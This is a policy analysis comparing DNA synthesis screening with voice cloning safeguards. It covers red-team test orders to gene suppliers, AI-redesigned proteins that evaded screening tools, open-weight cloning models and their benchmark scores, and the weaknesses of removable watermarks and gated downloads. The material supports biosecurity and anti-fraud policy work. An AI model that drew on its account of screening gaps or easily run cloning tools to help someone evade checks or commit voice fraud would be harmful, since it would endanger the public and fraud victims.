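The benefits of screening are much harder to estimate. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends on guesses about how likely a deliberate epidemic is and how many attempts screening would stop. The analysis therefore gives stronger support to the claim that screening is cheap compared with a disaster than to the specific ratio of 3.5.

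### How consistently companies do it

Suppliers largely agree on the screening steps but differ on what counts as passing. Carter and colleagues list questions that the guidance leaves open, including whether a working email address is enough to identify someone ordering harmless DNA, and whether a supplier should ever ship to a home. For sequences of concern, the UK guidance and the IGSC protocol mention government identity documents, while the 2024 US framework and the international standard do not. Carter and colleagues conclude that customer screening isn't yet uniform enough for anyone to certify that a supplier does it properly.

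When asked what they need a sequence for, many customers write only "research purposes". Detailed answers can be just as hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. Some suppliers also worry about offending customers by asking them to prove they are legitimate.

Ordinary signs of respectability can mislead as well. A genuine scientist at a well-known university may use a private email account, which suppliers told Carter and colleagues is common in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Acelas and colleagues found that screeners more often missed warning signs in email domains when customers were Chinese. Some reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving experiments, so nobody there can sign the form. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, now accepts other evidence in its model forms, such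 as business registration or safety training.

Resellers remain the weakest part of screening, as they are for voice cloning. A company that buys DNA for others knows more about the final user than the manufacturer does. Such buyers are asked on the IBBIS forms to identify themselves and promise to do the checks, but this works only if they admit to being resellers.

Experts don't fully agree on which sequences are risky either. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) describes a proposal by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, first published in 2025. In test sets that the IGSC analysed, experts agreed on the risk of about 76% of sequences and disagreed on 5%. Too little is known about the rest to judge their risk. Beal and Alexanian suggest sorting sequences into "flag", "don't flag" and "uncertain", and enforcing rules only where experts agree. Governments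 could then penalise a supplier for missing an obvious danger without first settling every hard case.

Their plan would have suppliers first show that they have a working screening system, then meet performance standards, and later add refinements such as approving customers in advance. In September 2025, an industry group published the first standards clear enough to enforce, and voluntary outside testing began a month later. Much of this research comes from people who build or fund screening, so they are well informed but hardly neutral about whether it is worth doing.

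### What tests found

A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics research centre, found from suppliers' statements that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was widespread. But when Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT later placed test orders with 38 suppliers for genetic material from a dangerous virus, with the FBI's approval, 36 filled the order.

Those 36 suppliers weren't necessarily breaking any rule, because no binding US duty to screen applied at the time. Longterm Wiki's *Edison, Toner & Esvelt 2026* describes the resulting paper as evidence of a serious weakness in the regulations themselves. The test didn't measure false alarms, because it involved no ordinary customers. As in the tests of voice cloning services, companies could describe their safeguards accurately and still let through an order that an outsider thought they should stop.

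Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, tested whether screening tools on their own would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The tools missed many of the new versions at first. After developers updated them, the tools caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. That judgement was a computer prediction, because nobody made the proteins.

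The updates show that suppliers can repair screening software quickly once someone demonstrates a fault, but the remaining 3% still matters because one success could be catastrophic. That share may grow. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that lists of known agents will miss some future AI-generated sequences because those sequences will not resemble anything listed. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* concludes that screening needs both better technology and a legal mandate.

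*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It acknowledges that technical advances could make screening less robust than it had hoped, in which case it would fund other work instead.

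### Comparing DNA with voices

The table sets the two industries side by side. The entries for price, speed and customers describe typical cases, and both markets have exceptions.

| | Synthetic DNA | Voice clones |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous items | Possible but incomplete | Possible for public figures, but almost any voice could be a victim's |
| Price and speed | Often tens to thousands of dollars, with delivery in days or weeks | From $6 a month, ready in seconds |
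| Delivery | A parcel sent to an address | A file or a live stream |
| Customers | Mostly laboratories and companies | Many private individuals, plus businesses and their users |
| Suppliers | A consortium with a large share of capacity | Many vendors and no comparable screening consortium |
| Harm from one failure | Usually none, at worst an epidemic | Usually a loss to one family or company, occasionally wider deception |
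| Sharing warnings | Reports to federal authorities, with limited sharing between suppliers | Mostly each vendor for itself |
| Substitutes | Benchtop synthesizers | Open-weight models |

Lists work better for DNA than for voices because the danger of a DNA order depends partly on the sequence itself. A toxin gene deserves attention no matter who orders it, and the official lists are short. CSIS counts 63 regulated agents in the US, or about 150 items once export controls are included. The danger of a cloned voice depends on who hears it, so a blocked-voice list can cover presidents but not every private person whose voice could be used to deceive a relative.

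Voice cloning vendors have an advantage over DNA suppliers because a voice has an owner, who can agree to the cloning or refuse it, and the vendor can ask for a consent challenge. Nobody can consent on behalf of a virus gene, so a DNA supplier has to judge whether a stranger's research plan makes sense. Consent is easier to check, but checking it doesn't show whether a willing speaker is helping with a fraud.

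DNA orders take days to produce, so a supplier can telephone the customer without holding up delivery. The order also needs a delivery address, which the supplier can check and the police can visit. Turning a DNA fragment into a weapon would still take much more work, and some specialists quoted by Epstein and colleagues argue that the hands-on laboratory skill required remains a serious barrier. A fraudster, by contrast, can use a voice clone within seconds of receiving it, and the next obstacle may be a bank clerk or a suspicious relative.

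DNA customers are also easier to verify, because most work for an organisation with a website, publications and perhaps a biosafety officer. A hobbyist on a $6 voice cloning plan has none of these. Requiring proof of affiliation would turn away many people who only want to narrate their own videos. Professional users of voice cloning, such as studios and hospitals, are more like DNA customers.

The two markets also differ in structure. In 2017 the IGSC estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The article treats the other 20% as unscreened, which is probably an overstatement because a company can screen without joining. The figure is also nine years old. Even so, a few large firms could set a standard for most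 of the gene synthesis market. If a few large voice cloning vendors set one, a customer they refused could find a smaller vendor within minutes.

Neither industry shares warnings well. In 2010 the US government rejected a shared list of approved DNA customers, partly because suppliers would have had to reveal their customers. The new policy instead has the verified screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. A service that works for several suppliers can also withhold confidential information from each of them. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, compares orders with its database in encrypted form, which protects both the customer's design and the list of dangerous sequences. Voice cloning vendors could try something similar with blocked voices, but it would be harder. Two recordings of the same person never produce identical embeddings, so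 the system would have to measure how similar two embeddings are without revealing either one.

### Benchtop machines and downloadable models

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA without placing an order, much as an open-weight model lets someone clone a voice without a vendor. But regulators have more ways to control synthesizers. Under the new US policy, a machine must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The manufacturer also knows who bought the machine and has to resupply its chemicals. Carter and colleagues note that British guidance already covers sales of some specialised chemicals. A downloaded voice model needs no supplies, and its developer may not know who has a copy.

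The control on benchtop machines is still mostly a plan. Gronvall points out that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to take back or replace the many already in laboratories. Monrad and colleagues consider secure machines essential to their 2030 goals, but as far as they know, nobody works on the problem full-time. Recalling a model file would be harder than replacing old machines, because nobody can recover every copy.

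### Practices a voice cloning vendor could copy

Tiered checks transfer best because they can cost far less for each fraudster caught. Suppose 10,000 people open accounts with a voice cloning vendor and ten of them intend fraud. Having reviewers check everyone at $14.04 per person would cost $140,400, or $14,040 per fraudster even if they caught all ten. If warning signs such as failed consent checks picked out 200 accounts that included eight of the fraudsters, checking only those accounts would cost $2,808, or $351 per fraudster caught. As a rough guide to what one fraud can cost, the New Hampshire resident lost $5,000 to a cloned voice, which is well below the cost per fraudster of checking everyone and well above that of targeted checks.

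At the AI-assisted price of $1.18 per check, screening every customer would cost only $1,180 per fraudster. But those checks rely on publications and employers, so a vendor would need other evidence for private customers. These figures also exclude the cost of losing honest customers who give up. A DNA supplier can justify spending far more per bad customer because a bad order could cause an epidemic.

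Follow-up questions are also worth copying. A vendor's software tends to block or allow a request, while a DNA supplier can ask the customer to explain. With slight changes, the two questions become whether the speaker agreed and what the customer wants the clone for. Many DNA customers answered "research purposes", which suggests that a vendor shouldn't rely on a blank text box. It could ask for a contract, a script sample or a link to the finished programme. Staff need training to judge the answers consistently. DNA suppliers use an IBBIS game with a dozen invented customers for this, and a voice version could include an impressionist, a bereaved son and a marketing agency on a tight deadline.

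The practice of keeping records carries over to voice cloning, but with a shorter time limit. Keeping records for eight years suits DNA orders because a crime may take years to come to light and the orders contain no biometric data. Consent recordings do contain biometric data, so a voice cloning vendor could keep them only for as long as a speaker has to bring a claim, and keep the less sensitive account records for longer.

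Vendors could also follow Beal and Alexanian's approach to common standards and start with the cases that nobody seriously disputes. Most people would probably agree that a vendor shouldn't clone a living private person's voice from an uploaded file just because the customer ticked a box. They disagree about parody, the dead and impressions of famous people. A first standard could require a working speaker match for every new clone and leave the disputed cases to each vendor. It would need an exception for people who can no longer speak, but it would still fit on a page, and an outsider could test whether a vendor met it in an afternoon.

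Test orders carry over without adaptation. NIST plans to test DNA screeners and suppliers directly instead of accepting their declarations, and a body that certified voice cloning vendors could do the same with volunteers' voices. Secrecy about weak suppliers carries over less well. Sentinel Bio wants public information to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might fill a dangerous order, which makes sense when a failed attempt could lead to a visit from the FBI. But a fraudster can try a voice cloning vendor's consent check for a few dollars, so keeping weak vendors' names secret would mainly protect the vendors.

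### Using buyers to change sellers

Purchasing conditions are the most interesting practice to carry over to voice cloning, because they can work without a new law. Federal grants pay for much of the DNA that American laboratories buy, so requiring grantees to use suppliers that screen orders gives suppliers a strong reason to screen. The requirement's main value is that suppliers may find it simpler to screen every customer than to run a separate system for grantees. It does little to stop malicious grantees, who are presumably rare.

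No single buyer matters as much to voice cloning vendors, but governments, broadcasters, publishers and banks all buy synthetic speech. They could refuse to deal with any vendor that fails an independent test of its consent checks. A modest precedent is a California law that has, since 2022, required the state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours gene suppliers with safeguards.

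The condition should apply to every cloning product the vendor sells. If a broadcaster required safeguards only on the service it bought, a vendor could protect its business customers' clones and keep a tick box for consent on the cheap plan that fraudsters use. Speechify, for example, tightened the consent check on its developer service without saying whether its consumer product had changed. Large buyers may not care enough to insist on safeguards for every product, since the families who receive scam calls aren't their customers.

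### How much weight the comparison can bear

The DNA industry shows that competing companies can agree on checks before a law forces them to, and that the honest ones may later ask for such a law. Supporters of DNA screening want it even though some suppliers skip it, because each additional supplier that screens leaves fewer easy places to buy. A voice cloning vendor can make the same argument for a consent check that stops most casual abusers. The vendor also has some advantages over a DNA supplier, since it can ask the speaker for consent and test its own defences without handling anything hazardous.

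One argument against using DNA screening as a model for voice cloning is that DNA screening relies on a physical bottleneck and is justified by the scale of the possible disaster. A week's wait for a gene is reasonable if it might prevent an epidemic, and a customer who is refused still has to find another supplier or an expensive machine. Neither condition holds for a 20-second clip. DNA screening's record is also weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. The industry had a common protocol in 2009, but most suppliers in the MIT test still filled the order. The first US policy with independent verification came 17 years after that protocol and won't fully apply until October 2027. No one has a count of attacks that screening has stopped, perhaps because few were attempted.

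DNA screening is a better guide to how voice cloning vendors should run checks than to how much protection to expect from them. A vendor that copies the DNA suppliers' procedures should get fewer unauthorised clones and better records, but it has no reason to expect the kind of control over supply that DNA regulators are still trying to build. A lawmaker who wants to require these procedures of every vendor needs to know how many refused customers would download a model instead, which can't be learned from the DNA example.

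## What freely downloadable voice cloning models can do

Someone turned away by a vendor can download an open-weight model and clone the voice on their own computer. This is more tempting if the clones are good and easy to make. As of late 2026, the best open models copy a voice about as closely as leading hosted services in tests that cover both, and at least one of these models runs on a phone. However, most of these tests come from the models' own developers, and the scores are easy to misread.

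### How close the copies are

Researchers usually measure how closely a clone resembles the original voice with the cosine score from speaker verification, as the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) does, and many multiply the score by 100. They measure intelligibility by having speech recognition software transcribe the clone and counting the share of words transcribed incorrectly, or the share of characters in Chinese.

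Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) published the most recent comparison with hosted services in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*. They work for Zyphra, an American company that released the small open model ZONOS3-Mini in November. The table shows their results for English, German, Spanish and Chinese.

| System | Similarity, read speech | Similarity, everyday speech | Errors, read speech | Errors, everyday speech |
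|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (hosted) | 85.0 | 76.4 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| ElevenLabs v4 (hosted) | 82.9 | Not reported | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Inworld TTS 2 (hosted) | 71.5 | 61.4 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| ZONOS3-Mini (open) | 83.1 | 77.5 | 2.6% | 5.0% |

The open model matches ElevenLabs on voice likeness and is within two points of Cartesia, but on everyday recordings it gets more words wrong than any of the hosted services. In Zyphra's earlier test in June, reported in *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026), Cartesia led in all nine languages of read speech, though its lead over the best open model in English was only 1.3 points.

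These scores can exceed those of real people. Across all the languages in the November test, two genuine recordings of the same person reading aloud scored 70.7 on average, while ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 83.4. The clones probably score higher because they copy the sample's microphone, room and mood as well as the speaker's voice. An early version of the model scored 58.0 against the sample it had copied but only 52.2 against another recording of the same speaker.

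Clark and colleagues also trained the finished model partly to score higher with the software that later graded it. This stage raised its average similarity only from 79.8 to 81.2, so it can't explain most of the result.

A system's ranking also depends on the grading software. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that two common encoders often rank the same systems in different orders. Either ranking may also differ from listeners' judgments. Tang and Groh tested eleven speech models, and the best accounted for 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgments.

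Many papers also compare a new open model with an old hosted one. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that beat ElevenLabs' older Multilingual v2 on similarity in all ten languages tested. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) still used published figures for Multilingual v2 in August. ElevenLabs had reached v4 by November.

ZONOS3-Mini is one of several open models that can clone voices. In the November test's full set of languages, the open models VoxCPM2 and OmniVoice led on similarity with 83.1, ahead of ZONOS3-Mini (81.2), Fish Audio Drama 3 (78.6), Qwen3-TTS (78.4), VibeVoice (76.1) and CosyVoice 3 (75.3). CosyVoice 3 got about half the words wrong, mainly because the test included many languages it doesn't support. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) reports error rates of 2.2% in English and 1.1% in Chinese for a larger version of CosyVoice 3. It also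 reports that IndexTTS2, another open model, did slightly better than the hosted MiniMax-Speech on English similarity and slightly worse on errors.

### What listeners hear

Blind listening tests are more informative than their small size suggests, because people sometimes disagree with the automatic scores. In *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral AI, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 beat ElevenLabs v3 on most automatic scores, but listeners preferred v3. In the paper's blind test, native speakers of nine languages compared Voxtral's clones with those of Flash and preferred Voxtral in 68.4% of cases, from about half in Dutch to 88% in Spanish. However, Flash is ElevenLabs' fast model, and the test used only two voices per language.

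Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, set a harder test and had no model of their own to promote. Three listeners heard a real recording from an office meeting and a clone saying the same words, and picked the one they thought was real. Listeners who couldn't tell the difference would pick the clone half the time. They picked Qwen3-TTS clones in 27% or 36% of pairs, depending on how the model used the sample. They picked clones from Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI, in 9% of pairs, and clones from the older F5-TTS in 1%.

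The listeners noticed that clones lacked background noise and breathing, and kept an unnaturally steady pace. A parent who answers a scam call has no genuine recording to compare it with, and a poor phone line may hide some of these clues. The clones would therefore probably be more convincing on a call than in the test, at least to people who don't know the speaker well.

Detection software did worse than the listeners. Baroudi and colleagues used a free detector trained on synthetic speech from 2019. It caught 86% to 91% of clones made with XTTS-v2, an older open model. For Qwen3-TTS, it flagged genuine recordings at least as often as clones in seven of eight tests. In the worst test, it flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the genuine recordings. A newer detector would probably do better, but a bank that chooses a detector only because it is free may get no protection from current open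 models.

### What it takes to run one

A model that produces excellent clones can still be too awkward for most people to use. The table lists the main requirements of three models.

| Model | Voice sample | Languages | Computer and speed | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | 10 | First sound after about 0.1 seconds on the developer's system | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
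| ZONOS3-Mini | 1 to 60 seconds in training | Tested in 35 | First sound in under 0.8 seconds on a phone and 0.45 on a laptop | Developer calls it open source |
| Voxtral TTS | 3 seconds, but only on Mistral's own platform | 9 | Needs a graphics card with 16 GB of memory | Non-commercial use only |

Voxtral's graphics card requirement is an obstacle for someone with an ordinary laptop, but ZONOS3-Mini does not have that requirement. Its smallest version takes up 0.66 GB, and Zyphra has released software that runs it inside a web browser. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, has published an even smaller model, Pocket TTS, which runs in real time on a normal processor and starts with a single command.

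Besides installing the software, the user has to choose between dozens of models, fix errors without a support desk and throw away bad clips. Baroudi and colleagues flagged 4.1% of the clips Qwen3-TTS made in one mode as possibly repeating, skipping or inventing words, although their method overestimates the problem. This work wouldn't stop a determined person, but it may put off someone who wants to make one cruel clip of a classmate.

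Such a person can also use a website that runs open models for its visitors. One site's *Pocket TTS* page lists the model in its free tier, with cloning from about three seconds of audio. A site like this receives the voice sample and the script, so it could apply the same controls as any other vendor, even though it didn't develop the model. A law that applied only to companies that train their own models would not cover it.

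### Holding a live conversation

NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, studied live voice conversion in September 2025 and described real-time conversation as a key requirement for voice phishing. It found the necessary tools and equipment "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means", according to the letters published by the Joint Economic Committee. The researchers are security professionals, so the finding is better evidence of what the equipment costs than of how quickly a beginner would succeed.

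Text-to-speech is less convenient than voice conversion for a live call, however fast the model is. Someone has to type each reply, or a language model has to listen and write it, and either adds a delay.

### What developers hold back

Developers can't ban a user or recall a file once a model has been downloaded, so some restrict what they release. The most effective way is probably to leave out the part that turns a new voice sample into something the model can use. Kyutai (2025) withheld this part when it released a speech model that July, "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually". Users got a collection of ready-made voices instead, and volunteers could donate more. But Kyutai didn't apply this restriction to its later Pocket TTS, which clones any sample when run locally.

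Mistral similarly restricted voice cloning in the public version of Voxtral. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the download page, lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's platform. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model, confirms that the public version returns an error when a user supplies a voice sample. The preference for Voxtral's clones therefore applies to a feature that the download alone doesn't provide. Mistral may also have had commercial reasons for the restriction. It sells cloning, and Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* notes that earlier Voxtral models had a licence that allowed commercial use.

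A missing component is harder to get around by changing the code than the other restrictions are, because the user has to build a replacement instead of deleting a check. Skilled people may manage it. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports adding cloning to models built without it. A fraudster can more easily pick a different model that already includes cloning, so withholding the component protects people mainly when the model is clearly better than those that include cloning.

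Gated downloads are weaker because the developer can make users log in, accept conditions or wait for approval, but can't control what they do with the file afterwards. In at least one case, another group republished a gated cloning model without the gate, which the model's licence allowed.

Licence terms depend on the user's willingness to obey them. A company with lawyers will respect Voxtral's ban on commercial use, and a developer could sue a website that ignored a ban on cloning without consent, but the terms won't deter a fraudster. Hosts can add their own conditions, such as the consent gate that Hugging Face demonstrated, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

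On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which can generate a 90-minute conversation between up to four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice 1.5B* lists its safeguards as a spoken notice that the audio is AI-generated, an inaudible watermark and logs of requests. Despite these safeguards, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code eleven days after the release because it had found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to its *VibeVoice* (2025), which doesn't describe the misuse. A copy of the documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, says the tool was disabled because of "widespread misuse".

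The model remained in circulation after the withdrawal, though the withdrawal may have slowed some casual users. Microsoft's page still links to one set of the trained parameters, and Zyphra included a larger VibeVoice model in its November 2026 comparison. The request logs couldn't have helped much either, unless people's own copies sent records back to Microsoft. In December 2025, the company released a smaller, real-time VibeVoice model, and it has since added more ready-made voices to it.

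### Building the mark into the model

If an open model's code adds a watermark after generating the speech, anyone who can edit the code can skip that step. The same applies to VibeVoice's spoken notice. Training the speech model to produce only watermarked audio is more durable.

In TraceableSpeech, a research system from 2024, Wu and colleagues first train the watermark together with the codec that turns the speech model's output into sound. They then train the speech model on that codec's representations. Because the parts depend on one another, removing the watermark should take more than deleting a line of code.

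However, the mark makes the speech much worse. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the speech's estimated naturalness fell from 3.7 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, and its similarity to the speaker fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Few people would choose such a model over an unmarked one. The mark was also fragile, since the detector found it in only about 9% of clips after they were processed with neural codecs.

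The watermarking system NeuMark-Native preserves speech quality by leaving the speech model unchanged. But if a developer published all the parts, a user could presumably run the speech model without the watermark. The published tests cover damage to the audio and don't show whether a user could erase a built-in watermark by training the model further.

Even a permanent watermark wouldn't identify the user, because every copy of the model would normally produce the same one. The developer could give each downloader a copy that produces a different watermark, but would first have to identify every downloader, and downloaders could still share their copies.

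### The case for open release

The most persuasive argument for open cloning models is that some people need a voice nobody can take away. When ElevenLabs banned Joyce Esser, the woman with motor neuron disease, she could get her voice back only if the company allowed it. A model on her own device would have kept working. It would also work offline, and after the vendor raised its prices or went out of business. Running it might be hard for a seriously ill person, so a hospital or charity would probably have to set it up.

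Cloning can also help train speech recognition software for people with speech disorders. The software needs many recordings to learn unusual speech, and making them is tiring for someone with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the speech muscles. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) describes generating extra training speech from one reference recording per person. The clones were consistent for several speakers but varied widely for one. They were also easier to confuse with other people's voices.

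Open models can also give the same patients more privacy, because a clinic that clones voices on its own computers doesn't have to send recordings to a vendor or rely on the vendor to delete them. Businesses make a related argument that open models give them independence from vendors. VentureBeat contrasted Mistral's release with services where companies "rent the voice, they don't own it", but wrongly said that Mistral had released the full model.

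There is less evidence for small languages. In Zyphra's June test, Cartesia had no results for Arabic, Indonesian, Thai or Tagalog, while three open models covered all four. But each of these languages has millions of speakers, and ElevenLabs could generate speech in them too. The better argument is that a university or a group of speakers can retrain an open model for a language no company finds profitable. ZONOS3-Mini comes with its training code, and Zyphra has already made small add-ons that let it speak English in one of 14 accents. At full strength, the add-ons raised the error rate from about 4% to 14%, so adapting a model still takes some care.

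Freely downloadable models also help researchers who build detectors. They can generate thousands of clips with known settings, share them and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, whereas a hosted model can change or disappear between experiments. Baroudi and colleagues could show how badly one detector failed on Qwen3-TTS because the model was public, and they published their audio so that others could check the result. A detector trained only on speech from open models may still miss speech from hosted ones, so researchers need access to both.

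The case against open release is that a fraudster can download the same model as a patient and use it without a vendor's controls or records. A vendor that finds a weakness in its consent check can quickly fix it for all its customers. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

Some of the benefits don't require a model that can clone any voice. A screen reader, an audio edition of a newspaper or a first synthetic voice for a small language can use the voices of people who have agreed to it, as Kyutai's donated voices show. But people who are losing their speech need copies of their own voices, and detector researchers need clones of many different people. Developers could serve both groups by publishing the general model and giving hospitals and researchers the cloning component under an agreement, though a leak would permanently end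 their control over who can use it.

A developer can reasonably argue that one more cloning model adds little risk when good ones are already available, though every developer can make the same argument. It is weaker when the new model needs no installation or copies voices well in a language that existing models handle badly.

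## Whether blocked abusers switch to downloadable models

Because anyone can download a good cloning model, some people conclude that vendors' controls don't reduce harm. They expect offenders who are blocked from one source to move to another, which criminologists call displacement.

The controls are useless only if blocked abusers can switch to an open-weight model, do switch, and then do as much damage as before. Current models are good and cheap enough that most people with a decent laptop and some patience can switch, but that doesn't mean they will. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may lose interest after one refusal, while a gang that lives on fraud will probably spend an afternoon installing a model. Those who switch may do less damage if their clips are worse or take longer to make, but they could also do more, since nobody limits their output or closes their account.

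### What is known about offenders' tools

Police and prosecutors usually describe what offenders took but seldom which software they used. In September 2026, Greek police arrested two members of a group that allegedly cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took more than €1 million (ENIKOS, *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»*, 2026). The next month, Mexican authorities arrested a former state treasurer and several relatives over an alleged extortion scheme involving cloned voices of judges, governors and presidential staff (Jamaica Observer, *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices*, 2026). *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) covers an American case. In the largest of these cases, US prosecutors accuse three men of using AI to impersonate executives and defraud companies of nearly $130 million (ABC News, *Trio used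 AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026).

Investigators don't appear to have publicly identified the cloning software in any of these cases. They could look for a downloaded model or a vendor's receipts on a suspect's computer, but prosecutors can prove fraud without either.

Some older cases suggest that criminals managed without today's vendors. The Joint Economic Committee letters mention a manager at a British energy company who wired more than $240,000 in 2019 on the instructions of a voice that sounded like his boss. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly sent $9,000 in bail money in February 2020 after a call from his supposed son. Both calls came before ElevenLabs existed, so any cloning software must have come from somewhere else, though the callers may have been human impressionists.

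Researchers have identified a vendor most convincingly in political cases, where the audio is public. Pindrop's analysis linked the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs, which reportedly traced the clip to an account. In November 2024, the security company Recorded Future described Operation Undercut, a Russian influence operation that added AI-generated voice-overs to videos meant to weaken European support for Ukraine. Recorded Future ran clips through ElevenLabs' public classifier and got a match. The voice-overs didn't need to imitate a particular person, so a consent check might not have prevented them.

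Security companies also learn about tools from what criminals discuss and sell. Recorded Future (2023) warned that criminals were already abusing voice cloning, and noted that many of the platforms it covered were free to anyone who registered. It also described criminals selling cloning services on the messaging app Telegram. Such evidence shows more about which tools interest criminals than about which ones they use in successful frauds.

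Resale lets abusers switch to downloadable models without learning to run one. Interpol's fraud report, covered in the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, describes "synthetic identity kits" sold on the dark web, which include voice clones, video avatars and biometric data. One skilled seller with an open model could supply hundreds of customers whom vendors had turned away. But the seller could equally be using a vendor's service through stolen accounts, in which case better vendor controls would disrupt all those customers at once.

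Some claims about offenders' tools go further than this evidence. Brookman, of Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee that in the vast majority of cases he had described, scammers used commercially available tools and did not create their own. That is plausible, but someone who downloads an open model hasn't created a tool either. He names the vendor for only one of the voice cloning incidents he lists, the Biden robocall. Winters (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters*, similarly argues on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that AI scams are not just the work of people misusing open-source models or buying tools on the dark web. The federation's tests of Speechify show that fraudsters could have used a mainstream service, but not how many did.

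The 2025 organised crime assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, describes voice cloning tools as easily accessible and usable without much technical skill, according to Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime*. Europol's annual cybercrime report, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), also warns that accessible AI tools make it easier to become a cybercriminal. Both descriptions fit a vendor's website as well as an app built on an open model, so they don't show whether blocked abusers switch to downloadable models.

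### Why known cases probably overstate vendors' share

Investigators have more ways to recognise audio from a vendor than audio from an open model. The vendor may have logs, a classifier or a watermark, and a detection company can collect samples from popular services in advance. A person who runs an open model at home leaves no account to trace. Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice may be the clearest sign that people misuse open models.

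This difference can badly distort the count. Suppose vendors' tools and open models each produce 50 of 100 fraudulent clips. If investigators identify the source of 40% of the vendor clips and 5% of the others, they will trace 20 clips to vendors and two or three to open models. Vendors will then appear to account for almost 90% of the abuse, although their true share is half.

Most fraud calls never reach this stage because nobody records them. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting voice phishing, relies on synthetic conversations because legal and ethical restrictions prevent researchers in nearly every country from collecting and releasing real ones. It builds on a dataset that includes real recordings, but only the synthetic part of that dataset was published.

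Researchers have also had trouble recording scam calls. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, monitored more than 100,000 telephone numbers set up to attract automated calls. Whenever their system began answering with a warning that it was recording, the number of calls fell, sometimes to a tenth of the earlier level. Only about a quarter of the recorded US calls contained any speech. Such a system would also miss most family-emergency fraud, because its numbers don't belong to parents whose children a caller could imitate.

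Surveys don't need recordings, but they rely on victims' guesses. Ferraro cites one by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, in which 26% of UK residents reported receiving a deepfake voice call within a year, and 35% of those said they had lost money. If these figures were accurate, about one UK resident in eleven would have lost money to a synthetic voice in a year, which seems far too high.

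### What happened when other sources closed

Web hosting is a close comparison, because some hosting companies verify their customers and criminals can run their own servers instead. Riehle, summarizing Europol's 2026 report for the legal journal eucrim, writes that some criminal groups are building their own infrastructure to avoid identity checks. They do this even though running servers is probably harder than running a small voice model. However, "some" could mean a few groups or hundreds, and a criminal business that needs hosting every day has more reason to set up its own system than someone who wants a single voice clip.

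Closures of "booter" services, which let customers pay to knock a website offline, give better numbers. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that after the FBI took down several services and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Skilled attackers could have run their own tools, as skilled fraudsters can with voice models, but many customers evidently didn't replace the service at once. The comparison is imperfect because arrests frighten people more than a refused upload does, and because the market partly recovered as other booters took over.

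Closing a repository is less effective when people have already copied the files. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models designed to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Open voice models are just as easy to copy, so this case is strong evidence that abusers can switch. It doesn't show how many Civitai users followed the models to Hugging Face.

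The same month, Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes made without consent, closed after losing a service provider. Its forums had offered advice and a place to commission videos, so the closure may have affected beginners more than people who already knew how to make deepfakes. Nobody appears to have measured how many of its users moved elsewhere. A voice cloning vendor that refuses a customer similarly withholds support and instructions, although the customer can find plenty of both online.

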